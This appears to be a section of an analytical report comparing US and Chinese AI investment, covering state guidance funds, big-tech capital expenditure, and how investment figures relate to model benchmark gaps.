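A growing gap in private investment does not necessarily mean that China is putting less effort into AI. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang describes other reasons why private money retreated. As tensions with the United States rose, deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. At home, new financial rules cut off a major source of private funding, and a government crackdown on technology companies began in 2021. By 2024, venture capital fundraising was at its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money going into funds. Private money, which the AI Index tries to measure, had become scarce in China, and state money had partly replaced it.

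### The $184 billion from government funds

The AI Index has warned for years that private investment figures leave out Chinese state spending. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that China's central and local governments were spending heavily on AI research and development. In October 2025 Haag wrote that private investment does not adequately capture China's state-driven approach, and the 2026 AI Index says that comparisons based on private investment alone probably understate Chinese spending. Both cite an estimate that government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. These state-initiated investment funds are meant to earn returns and serve government priorities.

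The estimate comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two databases of Chinese investment deals with company registration records and found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital. Almost three-quarters of the money went first to other funds, so they followed it through up to four layers of ownership, until they could trace more than 90% of the investments to individual companies. AI companies received 23% of the total, which would be $210 billion of the $912 billion. The lower figure of $184 billion may leave out money that they could not trace.

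Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is about $7.7 billion a year. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, spreads it over 2013 to 2023 instead, because most of the deals took place in those years. This gives $16.7 billion a year.

| Yearly state money added to Chinese private investment | US–China ratio, 2024 | US–China ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
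| None | 11.7 | 23 |
| $7.7 billion | 6.4 | 14 |
| $16.7 billion | 4.2 | 10 |

These ratios are only illustrations, because the funds did not invest evenly and the data, which end in the second quarter of 2023, do not cover 2024 or 2025. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but the average fell to 115 a year from 2019 as the economy slowed and regulation tightened.

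Beraja and colleagues also define an AI company much more broadly than Quid does. They classified 1.4 million registered Chinese firms as AI firms, and 9,623 of these received government money. Quid found only 1,605 newly funded Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2024. Recorded Future warns that the broad definition may make the $184 billion figure too high.

Some of the money may already be in Quid's total, which includes some government investors. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that 4,115 of the AI firms, which account for 52% of the government funds' AI portfolios, received both government and private venture capital. The robot maker Unitree, for example, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from a group that included the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and the private company Meituan. If Quid recorded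 the whole amount as private investment, adding the state's part would count it twice.

Comparing cumulative totals avoids having to assign the money to particular years. In Quid's data for 2013 to 2024, American investment is 3.9 times Chinese investment. Adding the $184 billion would lower that ratio to about 1.6 if none of the money were already in Quid's data, and would leave it unchanged if all of it were. State money could therefore greatly change the comparison over the whole period, but it is much less likely to account for the gap in 2024. Closing that gap would have taken about $100 billion in one year, more than half of what the funds invested in AI over 24 years.

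State spending may have risen since then. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding this to Chinese private investment, and adding the $11.2 billion that the US federal budget set aside for AI and information technology research to American private investment, would lower that year's ratio from 23 to about 4. But the estimate comes from a June 2025 news article, so it was partly a forecast, and public spending on AI can include much more than investments in companies.

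The sums that governments announce are even harder to interpret. In March 2025 China announced a national fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which press reports valued at $138 billion. Haag notes that the fund will spend this money over 20 years. According to Wang, the fund started with about $14 billion, and the larger sum is the amount China hopes to attract from regional governments and private investors.

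One reply to the argument about state money is that governments invest it badly. Haag warns that local government corruption could lead to poor investments, and cites Chinese press reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle in early 2025. The evidence from the guidance funds is more mixed. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose AI firms with fewer software products than private funds did, but that these firms then increased their software output faster from that lower base. SCCEI notes that the privately funded firms still produced more software overall. It remains unclear whether the gains justified the cost.

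Wang argues that Chinese state funding is wasteful for investors but effective at building industries. About 400 of the 500 electric-vehicle ventures that started between 2015 and 2019 later closed, but the survivors became very competitive abroad. In AI, a similar rush of companies into language models helped cut the price of using them by more than 90%.

Poor allocation is a weak reason to leave state money out of a comparison of how much each country invests, because venture capitalists also lose money on many of their investments, and Quid counts those in full. It is a good reason, though, to doubt that a dollar of state money achieves as much as a dollar of private money.

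### The capital expenditure of large companies

The AI Index's figure excludes large technology companies' capital expenditure, which is their spending on assets such as data centres and chips. In both the US and China, this spending is now larger than private investment in AI companies. *Artificial intelligence U.S. vs. China*, an article by the investment manager Capital Group, estimates it at $425 billion for large American technology companies and $57 billion for Chinese ones in 2025, and forecasts $791 billion and $118 billion for 2026. The estimates date from 31 July 2026 and exclude government spending.

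Other forecasts for 2026 give similar ratios. Goldman Sachs predicted in *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) that China's top internet companies would invest more than $70 billion, or 15 to 20% of the American amount. The rating agency Moody's later forecast about $140 billion for China, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

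| Estimate | Year | American companies | Chinese companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Group | 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
| Moody's, in Crowdfund Insider | 2026 | over $785 billion | $140 billion | 5.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | not given | over $70 billion | 5 to 6.7 |

These totals depend on which companies are counted. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for 2025 and around $650 billion for 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone. Comparing this narrower American total with a Chinese total for a wider group would understate the American lead.

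Not all of this spending is for AI, either, and some of it is abroad. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that AI investment within the United States will be $581 billion in 2026, about $200 billion less than the usual forecast for the largest American cloud companies. Goldman Sachs reached this figure by subtracting what those companies were already spending in 2022, adding spending by other companies, and removing projects outside the United States. Chinese companies also build data centres abroad and spend on things other than AI, so adjusting only the American total would bias the ratio.

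In 2025 the United States led China by about 7.5 to 1 in large companies' capital expenditure, compared with 23 to 1 in private AI investment. Leaving out capital expenditure makes China look weaker because large companies account for a larger share of spending there. Their capital expenditure was 4.6 times private AI investment in China and 1.5 times in the United States.

Adding the two kinds of spending together would count some of the same computing power twice. AI start-ups use much of the money they raise to rent computing power from cloud companies, which build data centres to supply it.

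The capital expenditure gap also reflects how much companies expect to earn. Lee points out that American cloud companies sell to customers around the world, while Chinese ones depend mostly on their home market, where intense price competition makes AI models less profitable. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026, while its net profit fell 75%.

### Investment and model performance

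On the day the 2025 AI Index came out, the Axios article *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) contrasted the 12-to-1 US lead in private investment with a much smaller lead in technology. American institutions had produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 from Chinese institutions, but the Chinese models had almost caught up in quality. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 31.6 points to 3.7.

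The 2025 edition also used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. Lee cites the next edition's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 and describes it as a narrowing. If that figure also comes from Arena scores, the gap had grown slightly since February 2025.

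These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of the votes, whether the scores are 1,480 and 1,440 or 480 and 440. But the lead is 2.8% in the first case and 9% in the second, because the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

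Estimates in months show the American lead more clearly. In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese generative AI models were three to six months behind. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were still several months or more behind and that American models were clearly ahead across a wide range of tests.

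Dividing performance by private investment does not measure how efficiently a country uses its money. By that calculation, China, with 97% of the American score and one twenty-third of the private investment, would appear to get about 22 times as much performance per dollar.

Most of the money in the investment totals did not pay for the models in the comparison. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, less than half a percent of the $109.1 billion that American AI companies raised in 2024. Research, staff and failed experiments add to the cost of a model, but much of the total went to companies that do not train large models, such as robot makers and insurers.

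The investment totals leave out much of the money that paid for leading models. Google and Alibaba develop theirs largely with their own revenue, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. China could therefore produce a leading model without adding to Quid's total. A year's investment also doesn't match the spending behind that year's models, because companies spend the money they raise over several years and new models build on earlier research and equipment.

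Catching up with a leading model also costs less than building the first one. Chinese developers can learn from published research, and some have used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American AI companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. The American total may therefore include part of the cost of Chinese models' abilities.

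Chinese developers have made real gains in efficiency too. Chan argues that distillation cannot fully explain their progress, and points to techniques that use only part of a model for each piece of text or store its numbers less precisely. American export controls gave them a strong reason to develop such techniques by limiting how many advanced chips they could buy, even when they had the money. To measure these gains, researchers would need to know the full development costs of American and Chinese models with similar abilities, including staff, computing power and failed training runs.
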